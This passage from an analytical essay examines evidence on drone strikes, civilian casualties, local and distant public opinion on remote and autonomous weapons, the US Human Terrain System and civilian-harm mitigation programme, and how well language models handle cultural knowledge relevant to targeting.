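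These results are about the killing of civilians, not the distance from which they were killed. The coalition's victims in Iraq included drivers whom frightened soldiers shot at checkpoints and people who died in air strikes. If remote crews or autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, this evidence would favour them, assuming Iraqis would have reacted to a machine's mistake as they did to a soldier's.

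### Drones over Pakistan

American drones attacked militants in Pakistan's tribal areas, along the Afghan border, for more than a decade. Many critics predicted that the strikes would create more militants than they killed. Patrick Johnston and Anoop Sarbahi tested this prediction in *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* (2016), using data on strikes and militant attacks from 2007 to 2011. They compared weeks with and without strikes in the same areas, controlling for lasting differences between areas and for events that affected all areas.

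Johnston and Sarbahi found that militant attacks were less frequent and less deadly in weeks when drones struck. Militants also killed fewer tribal elders, whom they often murdered for cooperating with the government. This is some evidence against an immediate backlash, but the CIA did not choose the weeks at random. If it tended to strike when militants had gathered in one place, and gathered militants were attacking less anyway, the strikes would appear to have caused the lull. Johnston and Sarbahi acknowledged that they could not study long-term effects or recruitment, the main concerns of those who predict a backlash.

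Asfandyar Mir and Dylan Moore studied the drone programme as a whole in *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence* (2019). They used information about American and Pakistani cooperation to identify the area where the programme operated, then compared how violence changed there and elsewhere after the programme expanded in 2008. In the year before the expansion, the area had about 21 insurgent attacks and 100 casualties a month. Mir and Moore estimate that the programme reduced these monthly figures by 9 to 13 attacks and 51 to 86 casualties.

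They argue that the deaths and damage from the strikes were too small to account for all of this, and that much of the drones' effect came from militants expecting to be watched. These militants stopped using phones, avoided meeting in groups and travelled less, which made attacks harder to organise.

The drones operated mainly in one small region, so anything else that happened there at the same time could distort the result. In February 2008 the Pakistani government renewed a truce with militants in North Waziristan, the district where most of the strikes later took place. The Pakistani army also fought a large offensive in neighbouring South Waziristan in 2009. Mir and Moore supply further evidence that the drones caused the fall in attacks, but no statistical comparison can fully separate the effects of a drone programme from those of a truce in the same area. Some militants may also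 have moved their attacks to other parts of Pakistan.

The programme also had help from local people. Pakistani officials shared intelligence for much of this period, and militants murdered villagers whom they accused of spying for the Americans. The results from Pakistan therefore reflect remote weapons used with at least some informants on the ground. A force without such help might do much worse.

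### How drones can disrupt militants while bombing loses support

The bombing in Vietnam and the drone strikes in Pakistan had different targets, which may explain why the findings from the two countries appear to conflict. Drone crews in Pakistan were often looking for members of organisations that had commanders, training camps and vehicles. Such organisations have to communicate and move, and both are dangerous with aircraft overhead. A Vietnamese village guerrilla farmed by day and lived at home, so he was hard to spot from the air, and a bomb aimed at him could easily kill his neighbours instead.

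The researchers counted attacks and casualties in Pakistan, but in Vietnam they also had data on whether the government collected taxes, whether children had a school and whether people joined local groups. If drones had halved the number of attacks in Waziristan but left residents less willing to help their government, the Pakistani data would show only the drop in attacks.

Disruption may also last only as long as the aircraft stay. Militants who give up their phones because of drones can buy new ones when the drones leave. Violence by the Pakistani Taliban rose sharply after 2021, some years after the American strikes had ended. The Afghan Taliban's victory across the border was probably a larger cause than the end of the strikes, but the Pakistani group had clearly survived the years of strikes.

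None of this depends on a person choosing the target. If militants fear an autonomous aircraft as much as one with a crew, they may hide from it in the same way. But fear makes people do what the attacker wants only if doing it affects their safety. American leaflets told Vietnamese villagers to expel the Viet Cong or expect to be bombed, but unarmed villagers could not expel armed men. Hamlets just below a threshold were bombed more than nearly identical hamlets just above it, so their people had little reason to think that loyalty would protect them. Elders would have as little reason to think so if a weapon could not distinguish a council from a war party, since they could stay at peace with the government and still be killed.

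## What people under drones and distant publics say

Villagers in Afghanistan and Pakistan have lived under armed aircraft, but many had good reason not to tell a stranger whether they considered the attacks legitimate. Germans and Americans can answer safely, but hardly any of them have been potential drone targets. One group could consider a weapon legitimate when the other does not.

### Asking Afghan villagers indirectly

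In 2011 an Afghan who told an interviewer he supported the foreign troops risked his life if the Taliban found out, and one who praised the Taliban might have feared a raid. Lyall, Blair and Imai (2013), in *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime*, therefore avoided asking directly which side people supported. Their team interviewed 2,754 men in 204 villages in five mainly Pashtun provinces, where the Taliban insurgency was centered.

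The study used an endorsement experiment. Interviewers described a policy, such as prison reform, and asked each man how strongly he supported it. Some men heard only the policy, some also heard that the foreign forces supported it, and others that the Taliban did. These versions were assigned at random, so differences between the groups' average answers should come from the endorsement.

Suppose, with invented figures, that men rated prison reform 3.6 out of 5 when nobody endorsed it and 3.2 when the foreign forces did. The 0.4-point drop would suggest that these men disliked the foreign forces. No single answer reveals what a man thinks of the forces, because a man who rates the reform at 2 may just dislike the idea. The method assumes that the men pictured the same reform in each version, but they might imagine a different one when told that the Taliban favour it.

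Interviewers also asked the men whether the foreign forces or the Taliban had harmed them or their families. Men harmed by the foreign forces supported those forces less and the Taliban more, but men harmed by the Taliban did not support the foreign forces any more than others did. In Iraq, however, both sides seem to have faced consequences for killing civilians, at least in some districts.

Lyall and colleagues explain the difference by group loyalty. The Taliban were mostly Pashtuns, like the villagers. People tend to excuse harm by their own group as an accident of war, but treat the same harm by outsiders as proof of what the outsiders are like. There may also be a more practical reason, which is that a villager angry with the Taliban might still have seen no point in turning to foreigners who would soon leave.

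Villagers were not harmed at random, since the foreign forces fought most where the Taliban were popular. A man who already disliked those forces may also have been more ready to blame them for a shell of unknown origin. The survey left out women. But if the result is right, a foreign force can lose support even when it kills fewer civilians than its enemy, because it gains little support when the enemy kills civilians. The harm came from raids and gunfire as well as aircraft, so the result concerns who did the harm and is weak evidence about the effect of the weapon used.

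### Conflicting surveys in Pakistan's tribal areas

Surveys that asked residents of Pakistan's tribal areas directly about drones produced widely varying results. The political scientist Ahsan Butt (2019) compares four of them in *Article Review 108*. CAMP is the Community Appraisal and Motivation Programme, a Pakistani non-governmental organisation.

| Survey | Year | In favour of strikes | Against | Neither |
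| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New America | 2010 | 22% | 76% | 2% |
| CAMP | 2010 | 29% | 59% | 12% |
| CAMP | 2011 | 6% | 63% | 31% |
| Yousaf | 2017 | 27% | 69% | 4% |

In every survey a clear majority opposed the strikes, but support ranged from 6% to 29%. The lowest and highest figures came from the same organisation a year apart. Opinion may have changed that much, since relations between Pakistan and the United States became much worse in 2011. The wording may also have changed, or the interviewers may have reached different people.

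Opinion varied between districts, which the averages don't show. Tahir and Ahmad, who have done their own interviews in the region, give CAMP's 2011 figures for the two districts the CIA struck most. In North Waziristan, 58% said strikes were never justified, compared with 71.1% in South Waziristan. North Waziristan also had the most support of any district, at 16.3%. Almost all of that support was conditional. 16.1% said strikes were sometimes justified if they were properly targeted and avoided excessive civilian casualties, and only 0.2% said they were always justified.

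All these surveys faced the same obstacles. The army restricted travel to the area, and fighting had driven many residents out. Militants killed people they suspected of spying for the United States, so residents could reasonably have thought it safer to condemn the strikes. None of the surveys used indirect questions like those used in Afghanistan, so nobody knows how much fear affected the results.

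### The interviews in *Living Under Drones*

For *Living Under Drones* (2012), law clinics at Stanford and New York University interviewed more than 130 people. About half were survivors, witnesses or relatives of victims, and most of the rest were experts and officials. People from North Waziristan described hearing drones all day without knowing whom the aircraft would strike. Some kept their children home from school. Others hesitated to help the wounded, because a second missile sometimes followed the first.

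Many had stopped going to funerals and councils. In March 2011 a drone strike killed about 40 people at a *jirga* in Datta Khel, where elders were settling a dispute over a chromite mine. According to the report, most of the dead were civilians, although a few Taliban members were present. The elders had told the local army post about the meeting ten days in advance. American officials insisted at the time that the dead were militants. Surveillance made the men who settled the district's disputes afraid to meet, as it did the militants.

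The clinics could not work freely in North Waziristan, so they interviewed most of these people in Pakistani cities. Reprieve, a British charity that campaigns against the strikes, had asked for the research. A Pakistani legal charity that represented victims in court introduced the researchers to many of the interviewees. Christine Fair, a political scientist at Georgetown University, criticised the report and others like it for conflicts of interest, poor sampling and leaving out Pakistanis who supported drones. She also thought that the researchers did too little to verify what people told them, and that they blamed drones for problems that also had other causes.

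These are good reasons not to treat the interviews as a survey of local opinion, but weaker reasons to doubt that the strikes caused the kinds of harm people described, since any study of how strikes affect survivors has to interview them. The fear is harder to attribute to drones alone, because the interviewees also lived alongside the Taliban and the Pakistani army.

### Whether drone strikes recruit militants

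Interviews with different people from the same district gave nearly the opposite result. In *Do U.S. Drone Strikes Cause Blowback?* (2018), the political scientist Aqil Shah found little or no evidence that American strikes radicalised local people. He began with 147 interviews in 2015. His interviewees included tribal elders, reporters, lawyers, businessmen and politicians from seven parties, including Islamist ones, according to Dawn's *Why drone blowback in Pakistan is a myth*. Seventy-nine percent of the interviewees endorsed the strikes.

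*Drone Blowback* (2018), Shah's summary of the finished research, reports 167 interviews. Most interviewees knew or had heard of somebody in their clan or village with links to militants, but none believed that the person had joined because a drone had killed a relative. They more often blamed the state's harsh treatment of the tribes, its deals with militants, and militants who forced men to join.

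Shah could reach these people because a Pakistani army offensive in June 2014 had driven about 800,000 residents into neighbouring districts. He used snowball sampling, asking each interviewee to suggest others, and acknowledged to the Carnegie Endowment (2016) that the sample did not represent the whole population. People tend to suggest others who think like them. Elders also had a particular reason to welcome the strikes, because the Taliban had been murdering them. The family of a man who had joined the Taliban for revenge was probably among the least likely to agree to an interview with a researcher from an American university.

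The 79% is therefore not comparable with the 16% in CAMP's survey, as Tahir and Ahmad objected. The two groups may also have had different alternatives in mind. By 2015 Shah's interviewees had lost their homes to an army offensive. He claimed that most local people preferred drones to the army's ground and air attacks because the army's attacks did more damage to civilians. The Institute for Policy Studies' *Coming Drone Blowback* quotes this claim critically. People who prefer drones to artillery may still oppose the use of both. War on the Rocks published views similar to those Shah reported, from another set of conversations with residents, one of whom called the drone "a justice-delivering technology".

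Tahir and Ahmad's more basic objection is that majority opinion cannot settle whether strikes help militants recruit. Militants were always a tiny minority, and a few hundred angry men could replace their losses even if everyone else approved of the strikes. Shah replied in Warscapes that there were hardly any figures on recruitment, so people who had lived under the strikes were the best available source.

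The value of these interviews as evidence depends on how many people each interviewee knew well. Suppose, for illustration, that strikes had driven 300 of the 800,000 displaced people to join, or about one in 2,700. If each of the 167 interviewees knew the reasons of ten people, they could account for at most 1,670 people, and the chance that none of them knew any of the recruits would be about 54%. If each could speak for 100 people, the chance would fall to about 0.2%. Shah's interviewees lived in close-knit clans, and one elder said he knew almost every family in his area, which favours the larger number. But people who introduce one another also know the same families, so the interviews covered fewer people than in this calculation.

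Shah's evidence from the rest of Pakistan is weaker. In 2017 the police in Sindh, a province far from the strikes, surveyed 500 detained militants. Asked what finally drew them to join, 41% gave unemployment or other economic reasons, 40% religious ones and 16% psychological ones. Asked what first made them think violence was justified, 41.4% cited Western opposition to Islam. The reported answers have no separate category for drones, so some of those who cited the West may have been angered by the strikes. The prisoners may also have given answers they thought would help them.

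Butt accepts that drones were more popular in North Waziristan than outsiders assumed, but he thinks Shah defined blowback too narrowly. Local people suffered even if nobody joined the Taliban, because militants looking for spies tortured and killed elders and their relatives. Butt also cites Faisal Shahzad, who tried to bomb Times Square in 2010 and named drone strikes among his reasons in court. Shah thinks Shahzad would probably have become a terrorist anyway. Shahzad's statement shows that strikes can be part of a motive, but not how often, and Johnston and Sarbahi's statistics did not cover recruitment.

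### Publics far from the strikes

Most Pakistanis were also a distant public, since they lived hundreds of kilometres from the tribal areas. They were more hostile to drones than the people living under them. In a 2014 Pew Research Center poll that Butt cites, 66% of Pakistanis disapproved of the strikes, 3% approved and 30% gave no opinion.

Butt argues that drones were an important cause of hostility to the United States. Obama more than doubled the number of strikes in 2010, and the share of Pakistanis with a favourable view of the United States fell from 17% that year to 12% in 2011. But American commandos also killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011, without telling its government. The largest drop, from 27% in 2006 to 15% in 2007, came while strikes were still rare, though one had just killed about 80 people.

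*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides the newest evidence on distant publics. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries for the study between January and March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three uses were non-lethal and three were lethal, and the machine's autonomy increased from one use to the next within each set. The table gives the average ratings for one non-lethal use and all three lethal ones.

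| Country | Finding supply routes in satellite images | Identifying targets for air strikes | Suggesting attacks during combat | Destroying enemy units without human intervention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 |
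| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 |

The autonomous weapon had the lowest rating in every country, but its average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom. Autonomy mattered much less when nobody would die. Germans rated the autonomous weapon 0.65 points below AI that suggests attacks, but they rated AI that controls drones to jam enemy communications only 0.19 points below AI that recommends evacuation routes. In several countries, people rated the jamming drones at least as highly as the evacuation advice.

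The uses being compared differ in more than autonomy, because suggesting an attack and destroying a unit are different acts. The autonomous weapon in the survey was also a "defence system" that attacks "enemy units", so respondents had no reason to think about civilians. Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have met more opposition. None of the six uses had a person on the loop.

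Respondents also agreed strongly that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Average agreement on another seven-point scale ranged from 5.49 in China to 6.17 in Germany. Yet a general objection to lethal autonomy barely predicted how people rated the six uses together. People whose objection was one standard deviation stronger (roughly the typical gap between a respondent and the average) rated the six uses just 0.02 points lower and the autonomous weapon alone 0.17 points lower. Belief that AI benefits society was a much stronger predictor. People whose belief was one standard deviation stronger rated the six uses 0.63 points higher and the autonomous weapon 0.74 points higher. People who were readier to use military force in general also gave higher ratings.

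People who saw AI as riskier were slightly more supportive of its military uses. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that they may want their own country to have a dangerous technology before its enemies do. Some of them may also have tended to choose high numbers, which would produce the same pattern. In France, 28.5% of respondents said they could not assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6% in China. Those who gave no rating tended to object more to lethal autonomy, so the averages in the table may overstate support.

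Ipsos had found much more opposition in December 2018, when it asked people in 26 countries about developing lethal autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Poll Shows Strong Opposition to Killer Robots* (2019) reports that 61% were opposed and 22% in support. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch coordinated, commissioned the poll. The wars since then may have changed some minds, but the two surveys' questions were too different to show a trend.

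Support also depends on military need. In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz gave Americans different reasons for having autonomous weapons. They supported developing the weapons more when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and were more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. Jungherr and colleagues cite later research that separates people who object on principle from those whose objection depends on how well the weapons work. Villagers under the aircraft have no reason to value the safety of American troops, which makes Americans more willing to use the weapons.

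### Objections to the machine and to the attack

None of these surveys and interviews asked people in a conflict zone to compare a remote pilot, a machine that a person supervises and a machine that acts alone. The closest comparison comes from the Open Roboethics initiative's *The Ethics and Governance of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015), an online poll that anyone could join. Of its 1,002 respondents, 60% would rather be attacked by remotely operated weapons than by autonomous ones. Most respondents lived in peaceful countries such as the United States, Canada and South Korea, and the poll neither included a supervised option nor specified which weapon made fewer mistakes.

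Claims about what people under drones would prefer therefore rest on inference, which is unsurprising if Williams is right that researchers have shown no interest in asking them. The inference is difficult because a person who condemns a drone strike may be objecting to a machine choosing the target, a foreign state firing, civilians dying, nobody answering for the deaths, or several of these at once.

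Only distant publics have said much about whether machines should kill. Among opponents of lethal autonomous weapons in the 2018 poll, 66% said that machines should not be allowed to kill, according to Amnesty International (2019). People in Waziristan were complaining about drones operated by human crews. A person approved the strike on the council at Datta Khel, so requiring human approval would not have answered the complaints of people who lost relatives there.

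Residents of the tribal areas cared a good deal about whether the force used there was foreign. In New America's 2010 survey, nearly nine in ten opposed American military operations against militants in their region, while about 70% wanted the Pakistani army to fight the militants. Shah's interviewees had since experienced the army's methods, and many favoured the foreign drones. Objections to outsiders can therefore weaken when the local alternative does more damage, so residents would not necessarily find a Pakistani autonomous weapon more acceptable than an American pilot.

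Civilian deaths are the objection most easily linked to accuracy. The survey did not cover machines choosing targets, so the 16.1% in North Waziristan who accepted properly targeted strikes might accept a machine that met that condition, or might have a further objection to a machine making the choice.

In the 2018 poll, 54% of opponents worried that autonomous weapons would be unaccountable, but the CIA's crewed programme was hardly accountable to the people beneath it either. Because the programme was secret, survivors had no American office where they could make a claim. In Afghanistan, Lyall and colleagues found suggestive evidence that small aid programmes for people harmed by foreign forces won back much, but not all, of the lost support. A state could offer the same help after an autonomous weapon's mistake, provided it admitted that it had carried out the strike.

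## Attempts to give forces local knowledge

The United States has tried to prevent mistaken strikes, as well as aid their victims, by improving what its forces know before they attack. It first attached social scientists to its brigades, later posted specialists on civilian life to its headquarters, and now increasingly relies on software.

### Social scientists with the brigades

In the spring of 2011, a British patrol in Afghanistan's Helmand province walked through a wheat field to avoid possible bombs on the footpaths. A man nearby shouted in Pashto that the British had wanted farmers to grow wheat instead of opium poppies and were now walking through their wheat. Sims recounts the incident in *The Human Terrain System*. The patrol included Ryan Evans, an American civilian who worked for the Human Terrain System, the US Army programme that attached social scientists to its own and allied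 units.

The first team, which had five members, joined a brigade of about 3,000 soldiers in Khost province in February 2007. *Human Terrain at the Crossroads* (Price, 2017) describes each team as including a serving or retired officer, several research analysts who gathered information in the field, and one or two research managers who handled the data. Members accompanied patrols, interviewed villagers (usually through interpreters), and briefed the brigade's staff. Other soldiers already dealt with civilians, but Civil Affairs units mainly ran projects and Psychological Operations units delivered messages. The new teams were supposed to study the population and pass on their findings whenever a new brigade took over.

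The programme grew from five teams to 31, with a budget of about $150 million a year, or nearly $5 million per team. It cost at least $726 million in total, according to USA Today. Three of its social scientists died. Bombs killed Michael Bhatia in Afghanistan and Nicole Suveges in Baghdad in 2008. Later that year, Paula Loyd was talking to an Afghan man about the price of fuel when he set her on fire, and she died of her burns in January 2009. A teammate shot her attacker dead after soldiers had detained him, and later pleaded guilty to manslaughter.

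The Army struggled to find people for this work. Few recruits were anthropologists, and many could not speak the local language. Green (2015), in *Turnaround*, acknowledges the early problems but argues that the programme later corrected its mistakes. Evans (2015) calls the original idea simple and promising, but his title, *The Seven Deadly Sins of the Human Terrain System*, suggests that he thought the Army carried it out badly.

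Some commanders were enthusiastic. Colonel Martin Schweitzer, who commanded the brigade in Khost, told the New York Times in 2007 that its combat operations had fallen by 60% since the team arrived. The team had noticed that one village had an unusual number of widows, whose sons might join the insurgents for the pay, and the brigade set up job training for the women. Steve Fondacaro, a former Army officer who ran the programme, gave an example from Iraq in ASIS International's *Anthropology and the Army* (2010). A team found that Sunnis in one area felt excluded from a provincial election because most polling stations were in the Shia south. The team suggested providing buses for voters, which the provincial government paid for, and the election passed without violence.

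In both cases the team gave officers a fact they could use, and the officers changed their plans. It is much harder to establish whether this reduced violence. A brigade largely decides how many combat operations to mount, so the 60% fall in them may partly reflect a change of policy. If the Iraqi election was the one in January 2009, voting was calm in most of the country, including places where no team had suggested buses.

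Evaluators of the Human Terrain System mostly asked commanders for their opinions. According to SOFREP's *Army Shuts Down Human Terrain System*, 95% of surveyed commanders found the programme useful. But commanders did not have to give up anything comparable to receive a team, and they could not know what they would have decided without one. In 2010, the research organisation CNA completed an independent assessment requested by Congress. It reported that commanders' opinions varied and that the programme had serious problems with recruitment, training and oversight.

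Christopher Lamb and colleagues at the National Defense University reached a similar conclusion in their book *Human Terrain Teams* (2013). In Small Wars Journal, they described it as the first in-depth assessment for the public. Most of the commanders they studied valued their teams, but the teams varied widely in quality and collectively made no major difference to the war. This is plausible because five people can help a brigade in one valley without affecting the whole campaign. The Army could have learned more by comparing brigades that had a team with brigades still waiting for one. The foreword to Sims's book instead refers to the lack of a strong empirical record.

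The programme left Iraq in 2012, shrank as brigades left Afghanistan, and ended in September 2014.

### The anthropologists' objection

The executive board of the American Anthropological Association (2007) condemned the Human Terrain System within nine months of the first team's deployment. Anthropologists promise not to harm the people they study and to study only people who freely agree to it. The board doubted that villagers could freely refuse a researcher who arrived with armed soldiers, or that they could always tell she was a researcher. It also warned that commanders could use the research to select people to attack, and that anthropologists elsewhere would come under suspicion.

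A month later, the association's commission on military work found nothing inherently unethical in applying anthropology to such work, according to *Final report launched* (lorenz, 2007). In 2009, after studying the programme for longer, the commission concluded that the programme did not meet the association's ethical standards. It recommended warning job seekers that the work was incompatible with the discipline's ethics, according to the website of the documentary *Human Terrain*.

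Defenders replied that refusing to help would lead to more deaths. They argued that officers who understood why young men were joining the insurgents could offer widows training instead of raiding homes. *Escorted Ethnography* accuses the association of not sincerely investigating the programme's merits. The programme's managers said that intelligence officers chose targets and that the teams took no part.

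That division is hard to maintain once a report reaches a headquarters. Gian Gentile, an Army officer who had commanded a battalion in Baghdad, argued that the teams added to a commander's general knowledge, which helped him find and kill the enemy whether or not the researchers wanted it to. The danger depends on what a report contains. A finding that widows need work is of little use for planning a raid, but Inside Higher Ed reported that analysts also used the field data to write about important local personalities and conflicts. An officer could use a list of a district's influential people and their enemies to arrange a council or to decide whom to arrest.

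There seems to be no public case in which a team's research demonstrably led to someone's death, but targeting files are secret, so this does not settle the dispute. The ethical objection does not depend on such a case, because the villagers could not control how the Army used what they said.

### What a civilian-environment specialist adds

After reporters exposed mistaken air strikes in Afghanistan and Syria, the Pentagon tried to make local knowledge more available to those deciding whether to fire. The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022) noted that the department's targeting staff had mostly studied how strikes affected the enemy and had fewer resources for studying the effects on civilians. *Civilian Harm* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the plan generally reflected the recommendations of nine earlier studies.

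Under the plan, each major command would eventually have a four-person Civilian Environment Team. The Department suggested an intelligence analyst, a "human terrain analyst", a civil engineer and an urban planner. If a commander wanted to destroy a weapons store beside an electricity substation, the human terrain analyst might report that a market fills the street every Thursday. The engineer might point out that the blast would cut power to a pumping station, and the planner might add that a hospital depends on that water. The commander could then choose a smaller weapon, another day or another target.

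The plan also provided for "red teams" to challenge the identification itself. A red team watching the white Corolla in Kabul could have listed innocent reasons for a man to load heavy containers into a car. This would have helped only if the strike cell had to answer the challenge before firing. Another part of the plan would have added information about civilian life to MIDB, the database that still listed the school at Minab as a military site in 2026.

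Unlike the earlier teams, most of these specialists would work in an office. They could draw on aid groups, public sources and foreign governments, and would be better placed to stop a strike than a researcher attached to a brigade. But they would learn about the market from other people's reports and could rarely ask the traders themselves.

The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023) turned much of the plan into standing policy that December. The policy came late, which delayed work that depended on it, according to the CIVIC (2024) review. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. Officials had trouble hiring qualified people, and the committee in charge did not assign responsibility for each task until December 2024.

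### The cuts of 2025 and the partial reversal

Progress then stopped. In March 2025 Stars and Stripes reported that the Pentagon was about to make deep cuts, although it would need Congress to formally close the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trained and advised the commands. By June the Army had folded the centre into other policy offices, according to *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025). The Army also stopped paying for a shared database on civilian harm that had been due to begin operating that October. The Inspector General found that the Pentagon had not fully met any of the plan's 11 objectives by the deadline.

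The table combines figures from Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), which carries a ProPublica investigation, and The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026).

| Staff | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole programme | Just under 200 | About two dozen, some part-time |
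| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | 40 | 9 |
| Central Command's team | 16 (Defense One) or 10 (The Intercept) | 1 |

The figures for Central Command may differ because some are for authorised posts and others are for people. Either way, the command had told the Pentagon that it needed at least nine.

According to Defense One, Defense Secretary Hegseth asked the major commanders to choose between cutting 65% of the staff, keeping only a small office in Washington, and ending the programme. Nine chose the 65% cut, the least severe option. The nuclear and cyber commands rejected all three options and asked to keep everything. Central Command warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. The Army's civilian leadership disagreed, calling the programme redundant.

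The commanders' support is notable because they might have resented staff who slowed them down, but they were also defending posts in their own headquarters. The Inspector General examined whether the Pentagon had carried out the plan, not whether strikes killed fewer civilians as a result.

Civilian deaths after the cuts cannot show how much difference the specialists made. The Pentagon confirmed that its spring 2025 air campaign in Yemen killed 153 civilians, and the school strike at Minab followed in 2026. But Hegseth also promised looser rules of engagement, and the United States was fighting larger campaigns, so deaths would probably have risen even with a full staff. The strongest evidence for the specialists is that their checks cover the kinds of error known to have occurred, such as the one at Minab.

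In April 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed restoring the programme with 70 full-time staff, about 35% of its former size. His memo said this would cover investigations, reports to Congress and payments to victims, all of which come after a strike. The proposal would also let regional commands rebuild their own teams, and how much it helps before a strike will depend on how many of the 70 staff work on those teams. In October, Central Command held a symposium on reducing civilian harm, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

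### Software in place of specialists

The shrunken centre has turned to software. Its annual report, dated April 2026 and obtained by The Intercept, describes a prototype assistant that helps staff analyse information about civilians during operations. The assistant runs on AskSage, the Army's AI platform, and in an Army exercise it cut the time needed to produce an assessment by 97%. At that rate, the 500 hours estimated earlier for checking 1,000 sites would fall to 15, or two days' work for one officer. However, the 97% measures only speed, not how many schools or hospitals the assistant missed, and a quick assessment based on an old record would still be wrong.

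DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had begun a more ambitious programme, Computational Cultural Understanding, in 2021. The aim was software that could discover a society's norms from conversations, with little human labelling, detect when somebody broke one, recognise emotions across cultures, and advise an American on how to repair a conversation that was going badly. Much of the early work used Mandarin Chinese.

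In *NormSage* (2023), Yi Fung and colleagues gave the language model GPT-3 a conversation and asked which norms the conversation illustrated. They then had the model check whether each proposed norm was correct and whether the conversation supported it. Human raters found the norms from Chinese conversations about as accurate as those from English ones. That was a good result for its time, but GPT-3 is now outdated. The approach also requires speech that the software can hear. It might help an officer at a checkpoint or in a negotiation, but drone crews usually have silent video.

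### What tests of language models measure

Newer models do well on written questions about everyday life in different countries. Tyler Chang, Catherine Arnett and colleagues (2025) built *Global PIQA* with contributors from 65 countries. Each question gives two ways of doing something practical, only one of which makes sense, and often involves a local food or custom. In November 2025 Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered 93.4% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. But Chang and colleagues found that accuracy differed by up to 37 percentage points between languages and was lowest in those with little written material online. Armed forces often fight in places where people speak such languages.

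Customs that change the meaning of words are harder. In Iran, politeness (*taarof*) may require a taxi driver to refuse payment and the passenger to insist on paying. Nikta Gohari Sadr and colleagues wrote 450 role-playing scenarios for *We Politely Insist* (2025). When the custom applied, five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, behaved appropriately in only 34% to 42% of cases. Native speakers did so in 82% and people with no Iranian background in 42%, although each group had only 11 people. DeepSeek V3 improved from 37% to 69% when the researchers prompted it in Persian instead of English. The model evidently had knowledge that it didn't use when prompted in English, the language an American analyst would probably use.

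Nathaniel Robinson and colleagues tested nine models on eight varieties of Arabic in *AL-QASIDA* (2025) and found that the models understood dialect better than they wrote it. This suits intelligence officers, who mostly need to understand dialect, but models could still make errors like the one in Gaza, in which the word for part of a weapon was translated as "payment".

Researchers often study the values of language models by giving them questionnaires written for people, such as the World Values Survey, and comparing their answers with those of different countries. In 2024 Yan Tao and colleagues found that several GPT models answered most like people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell questioned this method in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). They found that changing how the questions were presented could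 change which culture a model resembled, and that resemblance on some issues did not predict resemblance on others. A commander who asked a model how Pashtun elders would see a raid might therefore get a fluent answer that a different wording of the question would have reversed.

Newer models have since overtaken all of these, so their scores are useful mainly for showing which tasks were hard. Even a better score on a questionnaire would not test most of what a drone crew has to do. A question names the country and draws attention to the custom, but someone watching a video feed has to notice what matters before any question arises. A model that can state that elders in parts of Afghanistan bring rifles to councils may never use that information if another program has already described the scene to it as "12 armed men".

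*EgoNormia* (Rezaei and colleagues, 2025) came somewhat closer to this problem. It gave models short videos from a camera worn by someone in an everyday situation and asked them to choose what that person should do next and why. People got 92% right, while Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model in the first published results, got 45%. These clips showed people from nearby, so they are much easier to interpret than footage of a gathering taken from thousands of metres up. A stronger model might now detect that the men on the dirt road are old and sitting in a circle, but not what they had come to discuss.

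### Old facts, grudges and lists of names

All this knowledge goes out of date. A Human Terrain Team's accurate description of a valley could be wrong after the next harvest, once a family had moved or two clans had made peace. Database entries and the texts used to train a language model become outdated in the same way. Customs change more slowly than who lives in which house, so each kind of fact needs its own schedule for rechecking. The Marines who lived in Vietnamese villages could update what they knew every day, but they faced much greater danger than an analyst in Florida.

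Informants also have their own purposes. In August 2008 American and Afghan forces attacked the village of Azizabad in western Afghanistan. The United Nations concluded that about 90 civilians had died, while an American inquiry counted 33. Afghan officials said that a man involved in a local feud had supplied false information, and a court later convicted him. He understood the district far better than any foreigner, which made his lie more dangerous. A force can compare accounts from rival families if it knows which families are rivals. It should also expect frightened people to tell a patrol whatever seems safest. A language model trained on what people have written also reproduces their grudges and omissions, often with no named source that anyone could check.

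Even accurate knowledge can harm the people who supply it. During Syria's war, aid organisations gave the United Nations hospital coordinates to pass to Russia and other parties as places not to attack. Aircraft then bombed several of the listed sites. It has not been proven that the attackers used the list, but the bombings gave hospital directors good reason to hesitate before reporting their locations.

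A force could promise to use civilian data only to rule targets out. That would be better than no limit, and access logs could reveal some abuses. But if a map marks every house in a village known to shelter only civilians, it also draws attention to the unmarked houses. People missing from the data could then be in more danger than before.

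## What states now require of the human role

Governments argue mostly about whether a person must approve each attack, and less about whether anyone involved must know the place and its people. None of the American, allied or United Nations texts on autonomous weapons discussed here expressly requires such knowledge, although a force would find some of their provisions hard to meet without it.

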